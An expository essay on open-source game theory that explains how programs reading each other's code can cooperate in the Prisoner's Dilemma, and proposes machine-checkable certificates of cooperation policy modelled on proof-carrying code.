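# Machine-checkable declarations and certificates of an agent's cooperation policy

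## Programs that read each other and their different ways of cooperating

A declaration of cooperation policy is a published, machine-readable statement of when a software agent will cooperate with other agents. A certificate is a declaration with evidence that another program can check. The idea builds on open-source game theory, which studies games whose players are programs that can read each other's code before acting. Researchers in this field have found several ways for two programs to cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts that they will not, but a program built for one of these ways can fail to cooperate with a program built for another. Certificates might spare each agent from having to recognise every variant, but they might also just shift trust to the software that checks them, the companies that make the hardware or the people who hold the signing keys. Nobody appears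 to have deployed a system that certifies reciprocal cooperation, so the evidence comes from theorems, prototypes and older certificate systems built for other purposes.

### The game

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
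| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff. Whatever Player 2 does, Player 1 gains a point by defecting, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Player 2 has the same incentive, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. These payoffs come from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). Other papers use different numbers in the same order, such as 5, 3, 1 and 0 in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

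In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs its owner's move. If Player 1 submits *p* and Player 2 submits *q*, the moves are *p*(*q*) and *q*(*p*), and the table above gives the payoffs. The programs must halt; otherwise a default move, such as defection, applies. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*, with the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use.

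Two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium, even when they can read each other's code. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium in unrandomised choices in the original game carries over to the program game. The program game also has other equilibria, some of them cooperative.

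### Cooperating with exact copies

A cooperation scheme is a rule by which a program decides, from what it can inspect, whether to cooperate with another program. The oldest one fits in three lines:

```
ExactCopy(other):
    if other's source code == this program's source code: return C
    return D
```

Two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. According to Oesterheld, R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) found this equilibrium first, and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz rediscovered it.

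Howard (1988) shows in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* how a program can recognise itself without storing its complete text, which would make it longer than itself. The program consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program has this form and contains the same quotation. Howard imagines a tournament in which five such programs and five that always defect each meet every other program once. With 2 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, each defector scores 9 points and each self-recogniser 13.

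Tennenholtz showed that the trick works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any game, a player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player down. Any combination of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, with or without randomising, is the result of some program equilibrium if it leaves nobody below their threat point. The programs play their assigned parts against copies and punish a player whose program differs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, so many outcomes qualify. In one equilibrium, for instance, Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 defects half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. Strangers who both want an equilibrium still have to choose the same one.

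If cooperation depends on exact copies, programmers also have to write the same characters. Howard saw that a few extra spaces in one line produce a different self-recognising program, and that the two programs will defect against each other. Adding a comment has the same effect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and so does translating the program from C++ into Python. A programmer could instead store a list of acceptable programs, but somebody has to draw up the list in advance, and every program on it has to cooperate with the program that carries the list. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this form of cooperation brittle and opaque, and look for programs that can determine for themselves whom to cooperate with.

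### Cooperating on a proof

Their answer was FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. The name DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", came later.

```
DUPOC(other):
    search all proofs of at most k characters
    if one of them proves that other(DUPOC) = C: return C
    return D
```

The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can also state and prove facts about a program's output. If the system proves only truths, DUPOC never gets the payoff of 0, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate.

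The outcome is harder to see when DUPOC meets DUPOC. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches look certain to end without finding one. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what the programs would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

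They cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write □P for "Peano arithmetic proves P". The theorem runs:

> If Peano arithmetic proves (□P → P), then Peano arithmetic proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if the system can prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this statement only when it can prove P itself.

Now take two DUPOC programs by different programmers. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows, leaving the limit on proof length aside:

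1. □B → A, and □A → B. (This is what the two programs' code amounts to.)
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (Whoever can prove both can prove each.)
3. □(A and B) → (A and B). (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. A and B. (Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.)

Peano arithmetic can prove the first three lines, as the theorem requires. Line 4 is therefore provable too, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Line 1 is the only fact about the two programs that the argument uses, so they can differ in their text, their programming language and, within limits, their formal system.

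Without the limit k, DUPOC would not be a program, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, which implies that two DUPOC programs cooperate once k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized the bounded-length theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. Where an outcome depends on an unsettled question about proof lengths, they state that dependence in their theorem.

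If the default is reversed, the same logic leads to defection. Critch and colleagues define CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. For large k, two CUPODs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. This happens even though CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC, since it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. The text of the two programs differs by only a few swapped letters, and a recogniser, the part of an agent that decides whether a counterpart follows a given scheme, would have to detect that difference.

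### Three further schemes

Critch and colleagues also propose CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCIC(other):
    search all proofs of at most k characters
    if one of them proves that
        "if CIMCIC(other) = C, then other(CIMCIC) = C": return C
    return D
```

This condition is weaker than DUPOC's, because CIMCIC only has to prove that the other program cooperates if CIMCIC does. When the other program plainly copies its opponent's move, this implication follows directly from its code. Two CIMCICs also cooperate with each other when k is large, again by Löb's theorem. A short proof that both cooperate would yield a proof of the implication, which would make both cooperate, and for large k a statement whose proof would make it true in this way is provable. CIMCIC is also safe from exploitation, since it cooperates only when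 it has proved that the other program will do the same.

PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, is a less generous relative of DUPOC. When DUPOC meets a program that cooperates with everybody, it cooperates and earns 3, where it could have defected and earned 4. PrudentBot adds a test to catch such opponents:

```
PrudentBot(other):
    if PA proves that other(PrudentBot) = C
       and PA+1 proves that other(DefectBot) = D: return C
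    return D
```

DefectBot always defects, PA is Peano arithmetic, and PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The second test needs the stronger system because showing that DUPOC defects against DefectBot requires showing that DUPOC finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If both tests used the same system, PrudentBot would fail to cooperate even with its own copy. Oesterheld loosens the second test so that the other program need only defect against DefectBot with at least some set probability, which allows for programs that randomise. He also notes that open problems remain for versions of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length, so the results about PrudentBot are further from a program somebody could run than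 those about DUPOC.

The last scheme does without proofs. It runs the other program and copies what it does, except that now and then it cooperates without looking:

```
GroundedFairBot(other):
    with probability ε: return C
    return other(GroundedFairBot)
```

Without the first line, two such programs would never finish, because each would keep running the other. With ε at 0.1, the chain passes through ten programs on average before one cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. The random cooperation leaves the program slightly open to exploitation. A player who always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. This exceeds the 3 from cooperating when ε is above 2/3, so the theorem that two of these programs form an equilibrium requires ε to be at most 2/3.

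Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation to proof for practical reasons. Simulation is easy to program and works on opponents that are hard to interpret, whereas proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. But the simple version does not work with three players, because each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε new simulations would start faster than old ones end.

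### When the schemes do not match

Suppose one player submits the exact-copy program and the other submits DUPOC. Both players chose their programs to achieve mutual cooperation, and each program would get 3 against a copy of itself. The exact-copy program compares the two texts, finds they differ and returns D. DUPOC searches for a proof that the exact-copy program will cooperate with it. That statement is false, so a sound proof system contains no proof of it. DUPOC therefore reaches its search limit and returns D, and each player gets 1.

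Neither program has a bug or reaches a wrong conclusion about the other. DUPOC's owner cannot fix the problem alone. If the owner adds a line that recognises the exact-copy program and cooperates with it, the amended program is still not a copy, so the exact-copy program still defects and the owner gets 0 instead of 1. Oesterheld observes that the exact-copy program fails in this way against all four of the others, which do cooperate with each other given suitable settings.

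So the exact-copy program has to change. Its owner could make it also cooperate with any program that follows DUPOC's scheme, meaning one that cooperates whenever the scheme requires it. This would take a recogniser for DUPOC, another for CIMCIC, and another for each new scheme that someone publishes. Writing these is tedious for five-line programs, and it may be impossible for agents whose behaviour comes from a neural network, for the reason Cooper and colleagues give.

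The proposed remedy shifts work from the counterpart to the agent whose policy is in question. Each agent publishes a declaration of its cooperation policy, which is everything that determines when it cooperates, including the schemes it honours. The agent also supplies a certificate as evidence for the declaration. The counterpart runs a checker, a program that accepts or rejects the certificate, instead of analysing the agent's code from scratch. When the evidence is a proof, this could greatly reduce the computation needed. Critch and colleagues' programs try every string in alphabetical order until one turns out to be a proof, which takes time exponential in the proof's length. They remark that two DUPOC programs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second if the right proof were the first string on the list. Supplying the proof has a similar effect, because the counterpart only has to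 check it. Proof-carrying code, in which software arrives with a proof of its own safety, exploits the same difference between finding a proof and checking one.

The same paper describes a "cooperative affidavit", which is close to a certificate of cooperation but is meant for institutions. Representatives of two organisations inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel, attach their records, and sign a statement that both organisations will cooperate. The affidavit is not a contract and cannot be enforced. It works only because each organisation already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. A reader can examine the inspection records but has to take the signatures on trust, so these two kinds of evidence are worth keeping apart.

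Bare declarations, proofs, third-party signatures and remote attestations provide different assurances about a software agent. A bare declaration is an agent's statement about itself with no evidence attached, so a dishonest owner can easily publish a false one. A proof is a formal derivation showing that a particular program text has the declared property, and a checker can verify it without trusting its author. A third party's signature shows that the holder of a certain key vouches for a statement about the agent, so its value depends on how well that certifier examined the agent and guards the key. A remote attestation is a hardware-signed report identifying the software running on that hardware, and by itself it doesn't show whether the software cooperates.

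In the example, DUPOC's owner could publish a proof that the program follows its scheme, and the other player could rewrite the exact-copy program to accept such proofs. The proof would be enough in a program game, where each program receives the other's true text by definition. Over a network, however, the other machine may be running a different program from the one the proof covers. An attestation could show that the machine is running the proven program, but this would add the hardware and its maker to the trusted base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

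## What a declared cooperation policy must state

Before anyone can prove or sign a declaration, its author has to decide what it claims. Checking that a claim is true of a program doesn't establish that the claim is worth relying on.

### Claims by name and claims by behaviour

An agent can declare its policy by name ("I honour scheme 3") or by behaviour ("I cooperate with every program that satisfies condition F"). Programmers have tried the crudest kind of declaration by name. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of open-source programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many entries searched the other program's text for a string meaning "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it and otherwise defected. Filan doubts that this makes sense, though he thinks such tricks may be better than nothing for a program that can't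 do much computation. A program can exploit this strategy by including the string in a comment and then defecting, which earns it 4 and leaves the trusting program with 0.

Evidence would prevent false declarations, but identifying schemes by name would still cause problems. A counterpart that receives the name "scheme 3" must already have the author's definition of that scheme. Names in the literature on program games are already inconsistent. FairBot and DUPOC are the same scheme, while "PrudentBot" refers to both the original program and Oesterheld's version, which has a looser second test. An agent built before scheme 3 was defined learns nothing from the name. Comparing names does, however, take almost no computation.

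With a claim by behaviour, the counterpart doesn't need the list of schemes. It needs only the claim language (the formal language in which declarations are written) and a way to tell whether it itself satisfies F. Critch (2016) provides a good model for such a claim. He calls an agent G-fair if, roughly, it cooperates with every opponent whose cooperation with it has a short enough proof, where the function G governs the permitted length. Any two G-fair agents cooperate, given large enough limits on their proofs. DUPOC is G-fair, and so is any other program that meets the condition, whatever its name.

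Not every condition will work for F. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a program's text from the function it computes, and point out that Rice's theorem applies to questions about the function. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So an agent that declares "I cooperate with exactly those programs that would cooperate with me" makes a promise that no program can keep in general. A condition about evidence, such as whether a checker accepts a particular certificate, avoids this problem because a finite computation can settle it.

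### The fields of a declaration

Suppose two programmers each decide whether to give the other access to a folder on their disk. A usable declaration for their programs would have to specify at least the following.

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Game and actions | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma; C opens the folder, D keeps it closed | The two sides attach "C" to different actions |
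| Counterparts covered | Every program with an accepted certificate for this same claim | A counterpart can't tell whether the promise extends to it |
| Protection against exploitation | Returns D unless the checker accepts | A program that cooperates with everybody qualifies |
| Program version | A fingerprint of the exact program text | The owner edits the program and keeps the old certificate |
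| Period of validity | Until 31 December | Counterparts rely on a policy that the owner has dropped |
| Proof system and checker | Peano arithmetic, checker version 2 | One side rejects proofs that the other accepts |

The protection field is easy to overlook. A program that cooperates with everybody honours every scheme, because it cooperates whenever a scheme calls for it. Its declaration would be true, but anyone could take 4 from it. A counterpart may also care whether a program is protected. PrudentBot, for example, defects against programs that cooperate with everybody.

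A declaration must state the version of the program text it covers, because a proof about one text doesn't apply to any other, and changing one character can turn a cooperator into a defector. The proof stays valid for that text indefinitely, but the declaration must also give a period to show how long the owner promises to keep using it. Neither field matters much in a program game, because each player submits one program for one game.

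*Comparing Payor & Löb*, an online essay on proof-based cooperation, warns that agreements based on Löb's theorem are very sensitive to the strength of the proof system each side uses. Even if an agent considers two systems equally trustworthy, the choice between them might determine whether cooperation succeeds.

### A claim that refers to itself

The obvious condition to put in the second field is reciprocity, meaning that the agent cooperates with programs that have the same policy. Writing this down leads to a regress that economists encountered in contract theory. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies players whose contracts depend on the contracts that other players offer. In one example, state A exempts state B's residents from its taxes if B has a "reciprocal" law. B's law cannot simply exempt A's residents unconditionally, because A could then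 keep taxing B's residents and lose nothing. B's law must also be conditional on A's law being conditional on B's law, and so on without end.

When each side's promise depends on the other's action, the promises can fail to determine what happens. Suppose two firms each promise to charge a high price if the other does, and otherwise to sell at cost. They could keep these promises by both charging the high price or by both selling at cost. If each firm instead promises to charge less than the other, they can't both keep their promises.

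A third idea is to add the word "reciprocal" to the language and stipulate that two states with "reciprocal" laws exempt each other. Peters and Szentes object that this builds the desired outcome into the rules and leaves out any contract that spells out the regress. The word also handles only the case it was coined for. If one state should exempt fully and the other only partly, the language needs two special words, and richer games need more.

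Conditions on texts fare better, because the texts exist before anybody acts. Let V be a checker that takes a program, a string and a claim, and accepts if the string is a valid proof in Peano arithmetic that the claim holds for the program. V always halts, since it only has to go through the string line by line. Each player now publishes a program together with a certificate, and each program receives both from the other side. The claim is:

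> **S**: this program cooperates with any program whose certificate for S the checker V accepts.

S mentions S, which looks like the regress again. But a text can refer to itself without containing itself, by including instructions for building a copy. Howard's self-recognising program did this with a quotation. Here the device is a numbering that gives every text its own whole number, called its Gödel code. Write a template with a blank, marked x:

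> This program cooperates with any program if V accepts that program's certificate for *the claim produced by writing the number x into the blank of template number x*.

The template is a text, so it has a number, t. Writing t into the template's blank produces a sentence, S. The italicized words in S describe the claim that results from writing t into the blank of template t, which is S itself. S is finite, and anyone who can do the arithmetic can recover the text it refers to.

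To be useful, S must be well formed and also have a definite truth value, which "this sentence is false" lacks. S is either true or false for any program that always halts, because it concerns only whether V accepts certain strings and what the program returns when it receives them. V is an ordinary algorithm that its author can write before anyone has thought of S.

### The program that only runs the checker

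No published paper appears to prove what follows, but the derivation is short. Consider a program that does nothing except run V:

```
CertBot(other, certificate):
    if V accepts certificate as a proof that S holds for other: return C
    return D
```

S holds for CertBot:

1. Take any program q and any string d such that V accepts d as a proof that S holds for q.
2. CertBot's first line applies this very test to q and d, so CertBot returns C.
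3. The choice of q and d was arbitrary, so CertBot cooperates with every program whose certificate for S the checker accepts.

The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem. It only compares the condition in S with the condition in the code, so it doesn't depend on which strings V accepts. CertBot's certificate is this proof written out formally. Its length grows with the length of CertBot's text and doesn't depend on CertBot's opponents.

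Two programmers can write their own versions of CertBot, even in different languages, and attach the proofs. Each program runs V on the other's certificate, V accepts, and both return C. Each player gets 3, and the exchange takes two checks and no search. More generally, any two programs with genuine certificates for S cooperate with each other, whether or not either of them runs V.

To earn the payoff of 4, a program would have to defect against CertBot while CertBot cooperates. CertBot cooperates only if V has accepted the program's certificate. If V is sound, meaning that it accepts only proofs of true statements, then S holds for that program. CertBot has an accepted certificate too, so by S the program cooperates with it and earns 3. CertBot defects against a program without an accepted certificate, which then earns at most 1. Two CertBots with their certificates are therefore a program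 equilibrium.

The words "with their certificates" assume that both certificates arrive intact. If CertBot's own certificate is lost or damaged, CertBot still cooperates with a certified counterpart, as S requires. The counterpart receives no valid certificate, so it may defect without violating S and earn 4. CertBot's owner therefore needs both a true claim and reliable delivery of the proof. One repair is to give each program both certificates as the other side receives them, and to weaken S to require cooperation only when V accepts both. CertBot would then run V twice, and the proof would need only one more line.

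CertBot's owner would like the protection field to certify that CertBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This is true if V is sound, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it if V accepts certificates of any length. A proof would imply that CertBot defects against DefectBot whatever string DefectBot presents, and hence that Peano arithmetic contains no proof of S for DefectBot. Peano arithmetic would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. PrudentBot's second test needed a stronger system for the same reason.

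The owner can prove the statement in PA+1, PrudentBot's stronger system. If a certified program that always halts did defect against CertBot, Peano arithmetic could prove both that it cooperates and that it defects, and PA+1 rules out such a contradiction. But a counterpart then has to trust PA+1. Alternatively, the owner can certify the weaker statement that CertBot returns C only if V accepts. This follows directly from the code, and counterparts who already trust V can infer the rest. Neither option proves V's soundness using only the system V checks.

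### Where Löb's theorem returns

DUPOC ignores other programs' certificates. It is less obvious whether DUPOC could hold a certificate for S itself, because the circularity is harder to resolve here. DUPOC cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate, but a certified counterpart may cooperate only with certified programs, and DUPOC's owner is still trying to get it certified.

To keep the argument short, we ignore limits on proof length and count a program as certified if there is a proof that S holds for it. S(q) means "S holds for q", and □ means "Peano arithmetic proves", as before.

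1. Suppose □S(DUPOC), and take any program q with □S(q).
2. By S(q), the program q cooperates with DUPOC if DUPOC is certified. Since S(q) is provable, so is this consequence: □(□S(DUPOC) → q(DUPOC) = C).
3. If a proof of S(DUPOC) exists, Peano arithmetic can verify that it is one: □□S(DUPOC).
4. From lines 2 and 3, □(q(DUPOC) = C). DUPOC's search therefore succeeds, and DUPOC cooperates with q.
5. The choice of q was arbitrary, so S(DUPOC) follows from □S(DUPOC).

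This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □S(DUPOC) → S(DUPOC). By Löb's theorem, it also proves S(DUPOC), so DUPOC can have its certificate. CertBot doesn't need this step because its decision depends only on the counterpart's certificate.

A real DUPOC with a proof limit of k characters supports only a weaker claim. Some programs can be shown to satisfy S only by very long proofs, and DUPOC could reach its limit before proving that such a program will cooperate. The claim would have to cover only counterparts with certificates below a set length, and the argument would need Critch's version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Nobody seems to have worked out how large k would have to be.

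With the limits left aside, S sorts familiar programs as follows.

| Program | Does S hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CertBot | Yes | Directly from its code |
| A program that always cooperates | Yes | It cooperates with certified programs along with all others |
| DUPOC | Yes | By Löb's theorem |
| CIMCIC | Yes | As for DUPOC, since a proof that q cooperates also establishes CIMCIC's weaker condition |
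| Exact-copy program | No | It defects against CertBot |
| PrudentBot | No | It defects against the program that always cooperates |

Certificates can remove some of the need to write a separate recogniser for each cooperative program. CertBot contains no recogniser for DUPOC or CIMCIC, yet it cooperates with both, and it would cooperate with a certified program built on a scheme not yet invented. But S excludes PrudentBot, a respectable cooperator whose policy conflicts with its wording. To admit PrudentBot, an author would have to write a narrower claim, which the program that always cooperates would not satisfy.

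Others have also found ways around Löb's theorem. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, an online post, shows how a whole group of agents can cooperate by means of a lemma due to James Payor. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let each agent cooperate if it can prove □x → x, that is, if it can prove that a proof of joint cooperation would make joint cooperation true. Then □(□x → x) → x holds by the agents' design. Payor's lemma is that x is provable whenever this implication is:

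1. x → (□x → x) is a tautology, so □x → □(□x → x).
2. Together with the agents' design, this gives □x → x.
3. Line 2 is now proved, so □(□x → x) holds, and by the agents' design x follows.

According to the post, the proofs are about three times as efficient as proofs that use Löb's theorem. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) gives five related constructions. However, the statement x concerns a particular group, so each agent has to know its members, while S leaves the membership open.

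### What the theory of contracts proves and assumes

The template that produced S is almost the same as one from Peters and Szentes. Their contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma has a blank x and cooperates if the other contract is the one produced by writing x into the blank of template number x. Filling the blank with the template's own number gives the exact-copy program, written as a contract. S instead uses self-reference to identify a shared claim, so the programs can differ.

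Their theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions. Each player submits a contract that limits the player's own actions based on the code numbers of all the contracts, and the players then choose among the actions left to them. Without randomisation, an outcome can arise in equilibrium if and only if every player gets at least their threat point. Tennenholtz had shown the "if" half for programs. The "only if" half holds because a player can always submit a contract that leaves every action open and then choose the best reply.

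They assume that courts enforce the contracts. No court enforces a declaration, so the program has to carry out the policy itself. They also assume that the parties share a formal language. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a contract can explain the numbering it uses so that a judge who has never heard of Gödel codes can calculate them. Agents with declarations would likewise have to standardise only one language, rather than a growing catalogue of schemes.

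Designers must choose how expressive the language should be. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that other researchers avoid the regress by restricting the contracts that players may write. Peters and Szentes instead allow every function that a formula of arithmetic can define. A contract can then require the other contract to represent a certain function, however it is worded, but no program can check this requirement in every case. Certificates make such a language more practical, because V can check a proof of a claim even when no algorithm could determine whether the claim is true.

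Publishing a policy can also reveal private information. In another of their examples, one player privately knows which of two equally likely situations holds, and each situation calls for a different pair of actions. An organiser who could ask that player and then give both players binding instructions would get them 3 each. With contracts, the uninformed player can respond to the situation only if the other player's contract reveals it. But then the uninformed player does better to sign a contract that leaves every action open and choose after learning the situation, which yields at least 19/6 (about 3.17) whatever the informed player does. The cooperative outcome therefore can't be an equilibrium. A declared policy that varies with its owner's circumstances would give other agents the same reason to keep their options open.

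### A true certificate of the wrong claim

Even if the proof is valid and the checker is sound, the claim may be the wrong one. Let W be a checker that rejects every string, and let S′ be the claim "this program cooperates with any program whose certificate for S′ the checker W accepts". S′ holds for DefectBot because W accepts no certificates. DefectBot's owner can prove this in a few lines, and V will accept the proof. A counterpart that cooperates with anyone who has proved some claim of reciprocity will then cooperate with DefectBot and get 0, although every statement it relied on was true.

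CertBot avoids this problem because it has V check only for S. The claims must now have identical text, but the programs no longer need to. This is an improvement, since thousands of different programs can share one short claim. But if two authors word equivalent claims slightly differently, their programs will reject each other's certificates. They can fix this by having each program cooperate when V accepts a certificate for either claim. Such a program satisfies both claims, by the same kind of short proof as CertBot. This fix works for claims that set a minimum, as S does, but not for a claim that also forbids cooperation with anyone who lacks a certificate for that exact claim.

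Authors can also test a claim by proving what follows from it. From S, anyone can derive that two certified programs cooperate and that DefectBot doesn't qualify. Anyone who tried the same with S′ would see the trick at once, and everybody who uses the claim can rely on one person's derivation. No derivation can establish that C stands for the right action. If DefectBot's owner labels an empty folder "shared" and writes a program that opens it, the program returns C and the counterpart gets nothing of value. Somebody has to compare the formal game with the real one, and a counterpart that relies on a standard claim is trusting whoever made that comparison.

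A defender of certificates can fairly reply that reading source code has the same drawback. An agent that analyses its counterpart's whole program must also decide which behaviour to look for, and can make the same mistakes about what C means. S at least fits in one sentence, so more people can examine it. I think this reply shows that certificates are no worse than reading source code on this point, but it doesn't answer the objection.

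Even when both owners get exactly the claim they want, outsiders may be worse off. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, shows that sellers whose contracts depend on each other's contracts can collude and achieve the outcome a monopolist would choose. He cites a study of two supermarket chains in North Carolina, Winn-Dixie and Food Lion, in which one chain's promise to match competitors' prices led to coordinated prices and left consumers worse off. Such contracts also permit competition, but he would still ban them. Two pricing programs with certificates for S would be in the same position as the sellers, so their certificates, though accurate, could lead to customers paying more.

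## Proofs that the receiving agent checks itself

Suppose two programmers have agreed on the claim S, that a program cooperates with every program whose certificate for S the checker V accepts. Each can convince the other's program that S is true of their own by sending a formal proof, without using a certifier. The model for this is proof-carrying code, which researchers developed in the 1990s so that an operating system could run a program without trusting whoever supplied it.

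### How proof-carrying code works

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the machine's memory and devices. Some applications run faster if the kernel executes a piece of their code, but bad code inside the kernel can overwrite anything on the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that code sent to the kernel should come with a proof that it is safe.

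In one example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each application. Each entry consists of a tag at some address r and a data word at address r + 8. An application's code may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero.

1. **The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy.** It contains a precondition, which lists what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code. Here the precondition is that r and r + 8 are readable, and that r + 8 is writable if the tag isn't zero. The policy also contains the axioms that a proof may use and a program that generates formulas.
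2. **The generator turns the code into a formula.** It starts at the last instruction and works backwards. For each instruction that reads from an address, it adds the condition that the address is readable, and for each write, that the address is writable. Where the code branches, it makes the conditions on each branch depend on the outcome of the test.
3. **The producer proves the formula.** The producer can use any method, and sends the code and the proof together.
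4. **The kernel checks the proof.** It generates the formula again from the code it has received, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula. If so, the kernel runs the code without any further checks.

For a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data word when the tag allows it, the formula amounts to this:

> For every r and every memory state, if the precondition holds, then r and r + 8 are readable, and r + 8 is also writable if the tag is not zero.

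This follows almost immediately from the precondition. The actual program is slightly trickier, because it adds 8 to the address and later subtracts 8 to get back to the tag. In ordinary arithmetic this always returns the original number, but the machine's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the axiom for this step applies only to numbers that fit in a register. If the kernel's designer forgot that condition, the checker would accept proofs of false statements.

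The kernel generates the formula itself, so a producer gains nothing by sending a proof about some other program. Altering the code on its way to the kernel usually changes the formula, and the old proof then no longer matches it. If the altered code still comes with a valid proof, it is safe too. The exchange therefore needs no cryptography or trusted third party.

### The packet-filter experiments

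Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which are small programs that select which incoming network messages to pass to an application. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the message and a small scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also protected certain registers and banned backward jumps so that every filter would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a workstation with a 175 MHz processor.

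| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check the proof (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) messages | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP messages from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) messages between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP messages to a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee generated them with a theorem prover that they call a toy. The prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it worked unaided, but sometimes a programmer first had to supply a fact about arithmetic.

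They then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 messages from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The usual method at the time, which interpreted each filter and tested every memory access while it ran, took about ten times as long per message as the filters with proofs. Compared with that method, the last filter in the table saved enough time to make up for checking its proof within 1,200 messages, or little more than a second of traffic on that network. The filters with proofs ran only about 25% faster than those using software fault isolation, which inserts extra checks into the code. Against that method, the last filter needed 28,000 messages to make up for the checking time.

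Necula and Lee also considered having a trusted compiler sign the code. They expected signatures to be faster to produce and check, though they didn't measure this. They objected that a signature establishes only where the code came from, and that a signer can sign an unsafe program. Signatures also require key management.

In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) applied the method to a more demanding property. He wrote an assembly-language function that adds up a list of numbers, for a Standard ML program to call. The function had to respect how the ML compiler arranges data in memory, so the policy consisted mainly of rules about data types. He used the same checker as for the packet filters and changed only the list of rules. This is encouraging for cooperation policies, since agents could keep one checker and give it new claims.

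Loops caused difficulty in both studies. To prove anything about a loop, the producer needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee certified a 39-instruction routine with a loop, and the kernel could check the proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the invariant by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, although this didn't happen in their examples. The measurements are good evidence that checking is fast for programs of a few dozen instructions, but they don't show that anyone can produce proofs for large programs.

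### From memory safety to cooperation

Each step has an equivalent for cooperation policies.

| Step | Packet filter | Cooperation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the policy | The kernel's designer sets rules for memory access | Both programmers adopt the claim S and the checker V |
| Generate the formula | The generator collects conditions from the instructions | A generator applies S to the program's text |
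| Prove it | The producer proves that the code makes only permitted accesses | The producer proves that the program cooperates with every certified program |
| Check the proof | The kernel runs the checker | Each program runs V on the other's certificate |
| Run the code | The kernel runs the code it has checked | Each owner runs their own program |

The last row shows a loss of assurance. A kernel itself runs the code it checked, but an agent on a network needs separate evidence of what its counterpart is running.

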